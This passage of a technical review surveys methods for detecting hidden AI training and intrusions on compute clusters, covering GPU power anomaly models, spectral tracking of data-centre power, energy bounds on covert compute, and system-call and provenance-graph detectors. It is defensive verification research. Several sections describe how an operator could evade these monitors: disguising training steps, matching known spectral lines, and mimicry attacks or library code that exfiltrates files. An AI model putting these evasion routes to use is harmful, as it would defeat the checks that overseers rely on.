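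Part of that rate reflects the tiny baseline. The same forests flagged 11% of the remaining windows from their own runs, so the change of day added about 18 percentage points. Differences in recording procedure do not seem to explain all of that increase, because when two runs were recorded to the same protocol two days apart, a forest fitted to either run flagged 22% of the other's windows. Given the small baseline and a different flagging rule from the main experiment, these figures do not predict the false-positive rate with a longer recording made on one day, but they support Kimpson's advice to record declared work over several sessions.

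That advice makes supervision more demanding. A verifier has to prevent hidden training in every session and return whenever the operator introduces a workload with a new signature. Scher and Thiergart hoped the repeated visits would be manageable because a large share of AI chips will probably run a few popular models.

### Classifiers on the same recordings

Kimpson compared the one-class model with five classifiers. Three were fitted to Kimpson's own recordings. The other two followed Gargiulo and Kulp's method and used their published data, with and without disguised training. The table shows how much of the hardest co-location run each detector flagged, and how much declared work it flagged by mistake.

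| Detector | Hidden training flagged | Decode flagged | Prefill flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class model, declared work only | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with declared work and disguised training | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Classifier with declared work but no disguises | 100% | 5.3% | Not reported |
| Classifier with separate recordings from the same GPU | 0.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe and data, no disguises | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
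| Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe and data, with disguises | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first two detectors were fitted to the same prefill windows on which Kimpson tested them, so their prefill figures are probably too favourable.

The classifier in the second row did nearly as well as the one-class model. It flagged every window of all the other types of training except those with irregular timing, where its worst run detected 76%. The test favoured the classifier, because its examples included the declared work and came from the monitored GPU. The test had too few decode windows to establish which of the two has fewer false positives. There were only 340, so rates of 0.6% and 1.5% correspond to two windows and five. As continuous monitors, the one-class model raised no alarms on decode and the classifier raised three, again in less than half an hour.

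The classifier's threshold was also so sensitive that a slight change in declared work could produce many new flags. The classifier gave 98.8% of the declared windows in the threshold set a score of exactly zero, so the threshold, the 95th percentile of those scores, was zero too. Once the first stage had identified a window as AI work, a vote for training from just one of the second stage's 500 trees was enough to flag it.

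The classifiers in the bottom three rows were fitted without examples of the operator's declared work. The two published classifiers failed in opposite ways. The third, fitted to separate recordings from the same GPU, missed nearly all of the hidden run and rejected all prefill. A verifier could not have told which result to expect from the examples used to fit them.

A flag rate averaged over all declared work can hide such an error. Kimpson required the published classifiers to flag no more than 20% of declared inference, and the one that flagged all prefill still passed. It flagged no decode, and decode windows outnumbered prefill windows five to one, so its overall rate was 16.7%. A verifier should therefore check the rate for each declared workload separately.

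Kimpson's versions of the published classifiers may have performed worse than the originals because of differences in equipment and features. On Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, Kimpson's version of their classifier was 90.8% accurate, while Gargiulo and Kulp reported 97%. Kimpson's comparison is better evidence that classifiers can fail on unfamiliar legitimate work than that one-class models are generally more accurate.

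### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's one-class model indicates undeclared work, not necessarily training. On undeclared non-AI work, the model was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier fitted to the same GPU raised no alarm. Both results were correct, because the one-class model is meant to detect undeclared work and the classifier is meant to detect training. Under a rule that forbids only training, however, the one-class model's alarms would be false.

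An investigator cannot tell from the anomaly score which alarms come from training, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a window contains training. A verifier could use the anomaly detector to flag undeclared work, then run the classifier on each flagged window. A low probability should not end the investigation, because disguised training might have fooled the classifier.

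Even a correct finding of training would not show that anyone had produced a useful model, as the run with discarded updates demonstrates. Nor does the anomaly score reveal how much hidden computation took place, although total energy use gives some indication. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount that an energy reading cannot rule out:

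hidden operations ≤ (R × D + E) / c

Here D is the number of declared operations and R is the uncertainty in the energy each one uses. E is the uncertainty in energy used for other purposes, such as cooling, and c is the least energy a hidden operation could need. The hidden operations must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 GPUs, the worst-case limit was 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. Rerunning the declared work reduces R, and with the tightest set of restrictions the limit fell to 5.9%. On a cluster of 10,000 such GPUs, that would still allow hidden work equal to the full capacity of 590 GPUs. The calculation assumes that the operator did the declared work, which a power meter cannot confirm.

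### Larger models, more GPUs and a determined opponent

Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, compared with at least 4 billion for the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's study. An operator who served many models under changing demand would also have far more to declare. The recording time would probably be manageable. Each run that Kimpson used for the fit and threshold sets lasted about 14 minutes, so two runs for each of 100 workloads would take about two days on one GPU. It is less clear that so many workloads would still leave a gap between declared work and hidden training. The gap was already small with three workloads, and every addition to the baseline widens the range of activity the monitor accepts.

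None of the disguises was designed to exploit the one-class model, but an operator who knew the declared baseline could adjust the hidden training until its score fell below the threshold. Kimpson did not test LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest disguise for the classifiers in both earlier studies. The contamination tests used ordinary training from Kimpson's own recordings, whereas an opponent would choose whatever did the most damage.

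The measurements have weaknesses too. The probe missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. The digitiser had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate, which can reappear in the data as slower ones. These fluctuations had little effect during training, but during idling they could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal in the measured range. Idle windows largely determined the threshold, so it might have been different with other equipment.

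Kimpson also did not test one probe on several GPUs at once. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs. According to Baker and colleagues, a separate sensor for every data-centre chip would require making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but it would measure less precisely, and a single GPU's hidden work would make up a smaller share of the signal.

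## Simulations of training detected from a data centre's power supply

A single meter on a data centre's supply cable would be even cheaper than one sensor per rack, and a verifier could guard it without trusting anything inside the building. But it records only the combined power of thousands of GPUs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues look for the rhythm of synchronised training, which alternates between high-power computation and low-power communication about once a second and should still be detectable in the combined signal. They tested the method on simulated power readings.

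### Following a line that moves

A power spectrum gives the strength of a signal's fluctuations at each frequency. A cycle that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz. Small random differences between training steps widen the peak but leave its centre in place. Overheating, slow GPUs and congested links cause longer-lasting changes in step length, so the peak drifts. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency over five minutes can miss a drifting peak, because its power is spread across many frequencies.

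The team follows the line with a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar that astronomers also use to search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into 16-second frames, each starting eight seconds after the one before. Five minutes gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate each frame's power spectrum between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in 23 frequency bins.
3. Divide the power in each bin by the frame's median and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is 0 for a bin at the median and about 3 for a bin 20 times stronger.
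4. Find the best path through the frames, using one bin per frame.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j. The second sum deducts one point for every bin the path moves between frames. Suppose a line with an L of 3 shifts by one bin. A path that follows it earns 2 points in that frame and 3 in each later one, while a path that stays put earns roughly nothing. In the simulated inference, the strongest bin jumps around at random. Reaching a peak six bins away costs six points, usually more than the peak is worth, so no path scores well.

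There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, because in each frame it keeps only the best path that ends in each bin. A worse path to the same bin can never become the better one, since both have the same options from there on. The search takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

### Five minutes of undisguised training

The training part of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. One large training run has 90% of the data centre's peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. For the baseline, the team replaced the large run with inference and kept the small jobs, so the tracker had to distinguish the large run's line from the weaker lines of the small jobs.

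With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the tracker detected every large run when the line's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 59% when drift was 0.1 Hz and 23% when it was 0.4 Hz.

The 1% figure is rough. The team chose the threshold so that at most two of 200 simulated inference recordings exceeded it, and two in 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

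Detection held up when the meter took at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. It fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with one-second averages, even at 20 readings a second. Two readings a second can properly capture only cycles of up to 1 Hz, but the tracker can still find a faster one because it reappears at a false, lower frequency. Many meters filter out such fast cycles before taking readings, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

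### Disguised training over a day

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that made training take 159% longer.

Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was much more effective. One form hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%. Neither should reduce the amount of text processed per second, but the model learned less from that text. In tests on a language model with 30 million parameters, the first form needed 267% more computation to reach the same prediction error, and the second needed 93% more. An operator would presumably choose the second, so 93% is the more relevant figure. Tuning the training settings separately for honest and disguised runs reduced it to 81%. At 93%, a run planned for 100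 days would take 193 days on the same GPUs.

That overhead is a serious problem for a company racing to finish a large model, but it may differ at that scale. For the first form, a standard formula predicted an overhead of 163%, while the team measured 267%. Under other assumptions about the training run, the formula's predictions ranged from 53% to 184%.

A training run usually lasts much longer than five minutes, which helps the verifier. It also creates a problem, because a 1% false-positive rate produces about three false alarms a day from 288 windows. The team therefore combined the windows into a single test. It compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without the large run. If p is roughly the share of these that score at least as high, the test multiplies a running total by

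1 / (2√p)

and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies the total by about 35, so two of them are enough for an alarm. A middling window multiplies it by 0.71. At an honest facility the factor averages no more than 1, and if the windows are independent, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the test raised three false alarms.

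The table gives the share of disguised runs that the test detected, out of 200 for each form.

| Disguise | Within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, 267% more computation | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Second form, 93% more computation | 44% | 75% | 87% |

Watching for longer would detect few of the remaining 13% of runs, because for nearly all of them the total did not grow on average. Step lengths were chosen at random, and only some evaded detection. The team assumes that the operator knows the detector. Such an operator could choose a length that evades it, so the share that escapes could be well above 13%.

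### Other sources of a steady rhythm

The tracker detects a cycle regardless of its cause. To see whether a more elaborate detector would do better, the team built three classifiers, two of which combined the tracker's score with other measures of rhythm. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly, but they also labelled five other loads as training at least 97% of the time. These included inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, and a GPU's own power controller. Scientific simulations that alternate between calculation and data exchange would probably be mislabelled too, so the method looks ill-suited to a general supercomputing centre.

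A verifier could list each facility's known spectral lines and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could adjust the length of the training steps so that their frequency matched a listed line.

The inference model is a more basic weakness. The team did not check it against measured power, and they built it without a steady rhythm, so the simulation cannot be used to test whether real inference has one. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of questions overnight, might well have a regular cycle. If so, a verifier would have to raise the threshold, and the tracker would miss more training. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) presents a model of inference power that might remedy this, since it is fitted to measurements from servers and scales up to a whole facility.

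The training model has better support, but it also lacks measurements from a multi-GPU facility. The team had readings from one A100, whose draw of about 370 W varied by only a few watts over the training cycle because a GPU working alone never waits for others. Kimpson's later recordings also came from a single GPU. Measurements from several machines support the assumption that the swings add up. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that the variability of power during fine-tuning grew in proportion to the number of machines, whereas independent fluctuations would grow only with the square root of that number. However, those profiles add up the power of individual processors, so they leave out any change the building's power equipment makes to the signal before it reaches an outside meter. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open collection of fine-tuning and inference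 recordings with ten readings a second, also covers GPUs rather than facilities.

### Measurements from a working data centre

The best facility data come from Dominion Energy, an electricity company in Virginia. In July 2025 its operators noticed power swings of 10–15 MW on a transmission line after another line went out of service, and suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data centre rated at 100 MW. The data centre's power had already been cycling at 0.4 Hz before the outage, and the outage only sent more of the fluctuating current down one line. A later paper from the company, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* by Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), identifies the site as an AI training load.

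This is good evidence that a training site's rhythm can reach the grid and remain measurable there. Dominion's instruments were easily fast enough to capture it, since the analysis used 30 readings a second. But the rhythm was often slower than the simulation assumed. Over about a year, the site cycled at 0.7 Hz for one summer, later at 0.4 Hz, and most often at 0.2 Hz, which is below the tracker's search band. The tracker might still find the 0.2 Hz cycle, because a cycle that isn't a smooth wave also produces lines at multiples of its frequency, here 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. Searching lower frequencies directly would require longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains only about three cycles at 0.2 Hz.

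The site's pattern also changed every few days. Mishra and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can cause many false alarms when normal behaviour shifts like this. They developed software that divides a recording wherever its spectrum changes. In one three-hour recording, it correctly marked the start and end of all five bursts of faster activity. It works only on complete recordings, so it could help a verifier sort past data into separate baselines but could not raise a live alarm.

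Neither paper matches the cycles to a log of the site's jobs or measures a large inference site for comparison, so the tracker's real false-positive rate is unknown. A recording from another data centre, which was not running AI training, gives some cause for concern because regular voltage dips produced spectral lines at 1 Hz and its multiples. The tracker uses power rather than voltage, but 1 Hz is in the middle of its search band.

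Grid companies' limits on power fluctuations may also weaken the signal. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits a facility's fluctuations to 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). A large training site might need batteries to comply, and these would also smooth the load measured by a meter outside. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the GPUs, or one on the batteries, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the batteries are inside the racks, either option requires far more access than one meter on the supply cable.

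### How much computation a meter can rule out

Many proposed agreements would allow small training runs and forbid large ones. The tracker cannot enforce such a limit by itself, because a line's frequency does not show how much computation produced it. Total energy could also be measured, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a companion paper by Kimpson and colleagues, found that in the worst case this cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a GPU's capacity, because the energy used per operation varies so much.

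On an A100, the cost ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly depending on the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The cheapest hidden operation costs about 0.51. Each declared operation therefore leaves enough unexplained energy for (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14 hidden ones. If the declared work uses a share h of the GPU's capacity, the most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a multiple of that capacity, is the smaller of

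2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the GPU uses for anything besides arithmetic. The second expression is the remaining time, doubled because a simpler number format runs twice as fast. The two expressions are equal when h is 0.42, which gives the 116%.

That limit assumes that every condition favours the operator at once, which may be impossible. But the team also ran hidden work on a real A100, and it took up 41% of the GPU's capacity without pushing energy use above what honest work could have used.

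The limit falls to 34% if the verifier can rerun the declared work and knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%, and no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. The limit falls to its lowest value, 5.9%, if hidden work also uses at least as much energy per operation as the two examples of language-model computation that the team measured. All these figures are for a single GPU. The team has no equivalent formula for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

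## Studies of process chains and system calls

A power meter records how much work a cluster does, but not which programs do it. An intruder who opens a shell on a training machine to copy a model may barely change its power draw, but the operating system can record the shell starting. On a Slurm cluster, a normal and a suspicious process chain might look like this:

- Normal: Slurm's job manager → bash → torchrun → eight Python workers → data-loading helpers
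- Suspicious: Slurm's job manager → bash → torchrun → Python worker → shell → curl, then an unknown program that curl has just downloaded

Shells and the download tool curl are common on clusters, but they are suspicious when launched from a Python worker during training, because the worker has little reason to start a shell. Researchers have modelled such behaviour using the order of a program's system calls, the rarity of each process launch, and graphs that link processes to files and network connections.

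### Short sequences of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or make a network connection. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by which calls tend to occur close together. The pattern was stable when standard Unix programs ran normally, and the method detected several common intrusions through sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints files. The work drew on an analogy with the immune system, and *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) traces that analogy.

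A later version stored whole sequences of a fixed length. Suppose the length is three and a normal run makes the calls open, read, mmap, close, open, read, close, where mmap maps a file into memory. The baseline holds five sequences, from open-read-mmap to open-read-close. If an intruder's code makes a network connection in place of the mmap call, three of the five sequences in the new run are missing from the baseline. The detector can count the missing sequences, or count how many calls in a new sequence differ from the closest stored sequence.

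Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal sequences either by running a program through as many of its normal functions as possible or by tracing it in everyday use. The first method can miss users' habits and cause false alarms later, while everyday traces may already contain an intrusion.

Sendmail only handles mail, but Python runs whatever script a user gives it. A baseline for Python as a whole would need system-call sequences from every library users import, and would probably contain most of the sequences an intruder needs. A separate baseline for each approved training script would be much narrower, but engineers would have to rebuild it whenever the script or its libraries changed.

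### Rare parents and children

A simpler baseline counts how often each program starts each other program. The rarity of a launch can be expressed as its surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ P(child | parent)

The score for a process launch is −log₂(P) bits, where P is the share of the parent's recorded launches that started this child. Each extra bit means the launch is half as likely. If Python workers have launched 1,000,000 programs and ten were shells, a shell scores −log₂(10/1,000,000) = 16.6 bits. If a backup script has launched 50 programs and one was a shell, a shell scores −log₂(1/50) = 5.6 bits.

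The backup script's score is also much less certain, because one launch in 50 is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 11%, which corresponds to scores from about 11 bits down to 3. A child that the parent has never started has a probability of zero, which would make its surprisal infinite. A common remedy is to add one to every count. With 1,000 possible programs, a new child of the Python workers then scores 19.9 bits and a new child of the backup script 10.0, because a new child is more surprising when the parent has a longer record.

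Software can score a chain by adding up the surprisals of its launches, but this assumes that each launch depends only on the immediate parent. Job scripts often use curl to fetch datasets, so a shell that starts curl gets a low score, even when a Python worker started the shell. Including the grandparent would correct this but leave fewer examples of each combination.

If the workers launch a million programs a day, each of the ten shells in the example would score 16.6 bits, even though they could come from ten engineers debugging their jobs.

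### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records how processes, files and network connections affect one another. In the suspicious chain, it would link the Python worker to the shell, the shell to curl, and curl to both an internet address and the file it wrote. It would also link that file to the process that later ran it. If the intruder waited three days and used a scheduled task to run the file, the graph would still connect the new process to curl, whereas the process chain would lead back only to the task scheduler.

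Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020), in *UNICORN*, turned such graphs into a baseline in four steps:

1. Label each process, file and connection with its type, then add the labels of the items that affected it. After three rounds, each label describes everything up to three links away.
2. Count how often each label occurs, gradually giving less weight to old events that have no connection to recent ones.
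3. At regular intervals, compress the counts into a list of 2,000 numbers, so that memory use stays constant however large the graph grows.
4. Group the lists from normal runs into clusters that represent stages such as startup and steady work, then flag a run that departs from them.

The model does not change after training, so an intruder cannot gradually teach it to accept an attack.

On recordings of ordinary activities such as watching videos and checking email, UNICORN raised false alarms on 96 of 125 harmless runs when its labels covered surroundings up to one link away, but on only two when they covered up to three links. It also found every attack in recordings from exercises run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, with a precision of at least 98%. Some of those results rest on very little harmless data. THEIA, one of the three datasets, had only two harmless recordings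 to divide between training and testing, so UNICORN's 100% precision on it is almost no evidence about false alarms.

The team's own experiment is closer to a training cluster. They recorded a server that automatically downloads, installs and tests software, much as a training job installs missing packages before it starts. They then attacked it, first with a package containing a remote-control program and then through a flaw in the Bash shell. UNICORN detected 96% of the package attacks with 85% precision, and 80% of the Bash attacks with 75% precision. Half of the test recordings contained attacks, so these figures imply false alarms on about 17% and 27% of harmless recordings. Attacks are much rarer on a real server, so at these rates nearly all alarms would be false.

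UNICORN can flag a recording but gives an analyst little help in finding the attack inside it. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a neural network that learns to reconstruct each event from the history and surroundings of the items involved, and it treats badly reconstructed events as suspicious. The system links 15-minute windows that share suspicious items, so that evidence of a slow attack accumulates, and then draws a small graph of the most suspicious events. For one attack, it reduced 32.4 million events to a graph with 29 links.

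On seven DARPA datasets, Kairos flagged every window that contained an attack. Of the 95 windows it flagged, 36 were harmless according to the original labels. The team then reclassified 20 of those 36 as correct detections because the processes involved might still have been under the attacker's control. This raised overall precision from 62% to 83%. The change is reasonable from an investigator's point of view, but the team made it by hand after seeing which windows Kairos had flagged.

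New programs also caused false alarms. In one dataset, all the false alarms came from a screen-capture program that was missing from the training data. When the team retrained the model on the false alarms from the first test day, both false alarms on the second day disappeared. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could exploit such retraining to poison the model.

### The same detectors on equal terms

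Results like these depend heavily on what counts as a detection. Kairos has perfect precision on three of the DARPA datasets when whole recordings are counted, but 71–82% on the same datasets when 15-minute windows are counted, before any reclassification. An analyst would ideally want the system to identify the individual process or file.

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight detectors, including Kairos but not UNICORN, in one software framework with the same data preparation and attack labels. They concluded that none was ready for practical use, despite published claims of near-perfect detection. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), who summarise this and related work in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that many earlier evaluations labelled everything within two links of an attack, or everything in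 the same time window, as malicious. Those methods labelled thousands of items per dataset as malicious, but the team found between 41 and 123 when they checked the records by hand.

The team measured performance by attack detection precision (ADP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detector scores 1 if it can flag part of every attack without a false alarm, and close to 0 if it finds attacks only along with many false alarms. A simple neural network called Velox had the best results on five of seven datasets. It converts file paths, command lines and network addresses into numbers and predicts which kind of system call links two items, without analysing the wider graph. On one dataset with three attacks, only Velox and Orthrus, a more complex detector developed by the same researchers, found all three with high precision.

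The comparison was more equal than earlier ones, but its main result uses each detector's best run. According to the team's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), training the same detector again can produce significantly different results. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found that the software also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that scored best on the test attacks. Nobody could choose a version this way before an attack had happened. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each detector and compared this choice with using the final version. The table gives the average ADP.

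| Dataset and detector | Version chosen using the test attacks | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Scores fell by 44–52%, but the simple detector still led on THEIA and the complex one on CADETS, so neither design is better on every dataset. Kairos did worse than either detector on both datasets. On CADETS, an analyst working down Kairos's list of suspicious items would have had to check 8,804 on average before finding part of every attack. However, Kairos was designed to flag time windows, so this test requires more detail than its original evaluation did.

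Moon and colleagues also show how much generous scoring can inflate precision. The detector ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on one dataset, of which seven were correct according to its own list of attack items. Its reported precision was 94% because its scoring rule credited it with attack items near an alarm and ignored false alarms near an attack item.

A programming error complicates the case for Velox. Its code scaled each item's description according to how many events involved it, so the network received some information about the graph as well as the text. Correcting the error lowered the ADP on CADETS, but the effect on THEIA was unclear.

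An even simpler test supports the idea that names alone reveal a lot in these datasets. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) flagged any process whose program name or path was absent from the training data. This allowlist, a crude rarity baseline, ignores parent processes. On all four DARPA datasets they used, it had a higher F-score than Velox, Orthrus and two other trained detectors at their chosen thresholds.

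The allowlist still performed poorly by practical standards. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 60% of attack processes on its best dataset, with a precision of 18%, and only about 1% on CADETS. A variant that matched exact command lines generally caught more attacks but raised many more false alarms. The allowlist also cannot detect an intruder who uses only familiar programs.

More complex models may need more complete records. On THEIA, where 87% of the descriptive fields were filled in, Guerra and colleagues' own graph-based detector nearly matched the allowlist's F-score and raised false alarms on 0.01% of harmless processes, compared with the allowlist's 0.24%. On the other three datasets, where 24–53% of the fields were filled in, it had no clear advantage over the other trained detectors. Recording full paths and command lines on a cluster should therefore help any detector.

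Many of these detectors set their threshold at the highest score among harmless validation processes. If there are N validation processes and new harmless processes behave like them, the chance that a new one exceeds the threshold is 1/(N + 1). With 10,000 validation processes and a million new harmless processes a day, that produces about 100 false alarms a day. In one test by Moon and colleagues, using less validation data alone raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

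### Computers in everyday use

DARPA's staged exercises have unusually repetitive background activity. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in over 96% of the exercises' processes, less than a fifth of the log entries were unfamiliar. On a real company computer, that was true of only about 65% of processes, and about 20% had only unfamiliar entries.

Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors, including Kairos and Orthrus, on data from two commercial security services. In one test, they trained the detectors on four days of data from a cloud server and tested them on data from the next day, when cryptocurrency miners broke into it. Four detectors did little better than chance, or worse, at ranking malicious items. The fifth, Nodlink, flagged 86% of malicious processes because their encoded command lines were very unusual. It also flagged 18.5% of harmless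 processes, which produced almost 40,000 false alarms from one server in a day.

That number overstates an analyst's workload, because the false alarms came from only 321 distinct programs, each run many times. On another computer, whose activity changed daily, three detectors flagged over 23% of harmless items. The researchers cut Nodlink's false-positive rate there from about 25% to about 10% by grouping similar processes and discarding groups that occurred often. The same filter might also discard an intruder's program if it ran thousands of times.

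Training detectors on one computer and testing them on another lowered their ability to separate malicious from harmless items by an average of 27%. Detectors may transfer better between identical training machines, because these often run the same container image, but a login machine or a shared research machine would probably need its own baseline.

### Attacks that imitate normal activity

Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) showed in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that attacks which imitate normal activity can defeat provenance-based detectors. A detector that judges a process by its surroundings is vulnerable because an intruder who controls the process can also control much of those surroundings, for instance by making it read ordinary files or open ordinary connections.

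Intruders cannot break the information flows their attack depends on, as UNICORN argues, but they can add harmless-looking activity to those flows. A better reply to the threat of imitation is that the added activity can itself trigger alarms, as Moon and colleagues found when they attached extra events to attack processes. But they did not choose those events to lower a detector's scores, as a capable intruder would.

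On a training machine, code hidden in a Python library can open a network connection and send files from inside an approved worker without starting another program. An intruder may therefore not need to imitate a normal process chain, because the existing chain does not change. Only the system calls, the provenance graph or the network traffic could reveal the theft.

### Training clusters and scientific computing

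None of these studies used data from a training cluster, so their error rates are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform there. Some of the best results depend on a small, stable set of programs. In DARPA's CADETS data, nearly 225,000 processes used 130 different command lines. Researchers on a scientific cluster may create 130 different command lines in a morning by changing a few settings.

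Cluster users also compile their own code. Each new program has an unfamiliar name or path, unless its author keeps the default name a.out, which makes very different programs look the same. If an administrator accepted every program run from a user's home directory, that would include any program an intruder put there using a stolen account.

Notebooks and coding agents make the problem harder. A notebook lets a user start a shell from Python at any moment, and a coding agent may do so hundreds of times an hour to download packages, compile code and run the result, which is almost exactly the suspicious chain described at the start of this section. If agents share accounts and machines with training jobs, the chain will soon be common enough that a rarity baseline no longer flags it. Running agents in separate containers would let operators keep strict rules for training workers and monitor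 agents mainly for attempts to reach other users' files or unapproved addresses.

Process baselines are most promising on machines reserved for long training runs from a fixed container image, because few programs should start there once training is under way. The baseline must still allow for restarts and debugging. Even a perfect baseline would miss an authorised user who runs the approved script with a different model or dataset, unless the change appears in the command line.

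NVIDIA's *Enhancing Anomaly Detection in Linux Audit Logs with AI* describes the company's own system, which uses a separate autoencoder for each server to score five-minute windows by features such as failed logins, package installations, deleted files and network activity. The developers trained the system on a month of logs that they believed to be normal and tested it on anomalies created with a security analyst. They say that it raises fewer false alarms than traditional rules, but give no detection or false-positive rates. This is a vendor's account of its own product and does not establish how well the method works.

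A baseline for each server also suits a fixed web server better than a cluster, where the scheduler may assign a machine to a different user every day. Package installations, a warning sign in Nvidia's system, are routine on clusters. A baseline for each account or approved job would still apply when the work moved to another machine.

Nvidia's figures give some idea of the processing required. One server produced 100 million log lines in a month, or about 39 a second, and the system scored 100,000 lines in about two minutes, or 830 a second. At those rates, one scoring system could handle about 21 servers, and a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would need about 60.

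A training machine could generate far more data if the monitor recorded every file operation. If eight workers each load 1,000 small files a second, and each file takes three system calls to open, read and close, one machine produces 24,000 events a second. Recording them takes processor time away from data loading, and because the GPUs in a job wait for one another, a delay on one machine can slow the whole job.

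Kernel-level tracing with eBPF can reduce monitoring overhead. eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel when chosen events occur, so software can discard routine file reads before they reach the log. Processes start rarely during steady training, so recording every start should add little overhead. A monitor could also record new outside connections and the creation of executable files. This would preserve the link between a download and the program it becomes without logging every training example that the workers read.

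## Monitoring of working clusters for faults

Most baselines in daily use on clusters are meant to detect broken hardware and slow jobs, not misuse. They have been used for months on thousands of GPUs running real work, so they provide the best evidence of how much normal behaviour varies and how often detectors raise false alarms.

These studies are much weaker evidence about detecting misuse, because people misusing a cluster may change their behaviour to avoid the monitor, which a failing memory chip does not do. Faults also tend to slow or stop a job, whereas someone hiding a training run would try to keep the approved work at its usual speed. The studies label only faults, so a cryptocurrency miner that caused no visible trouble would count as healthy work.

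### A baseline of healthy runs

*Prodigy* (Aksar, Sencan and colleagues, 2023) looks for problems that slow a scientific job without crashing it. Such problems are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because a program's running time can vary by more than 70% with the same input, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

Prodigy computes up to 794 features from each measurement on each machine. It keeps the features that best separate healthy runs from runs the researchers deliberately disturbed, then trains an autoencoder only on the healthy runs. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors in the training data. Its F-score was 0.95 on data from Eclipse, a working system with 1,488 machines, and 0.88 on a smaller test system. After installing Prodigy on Eclipse, the team reported 88% accuracy in detecting real anomalies.

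Even if only 1% of new healthy runs exceeded the threshold, scoring each machine once a day would produce about 15 false alarms a day on Eclipse. Prodigy also used the disturbances to choose which features to keep, so it may have discarded some that would reveal hidden training.

Prodigy scores each machine separately and does not compare the traffic between machines. It measures only the processor and memory, so it can detect a network problem only if the problem affects one of these.

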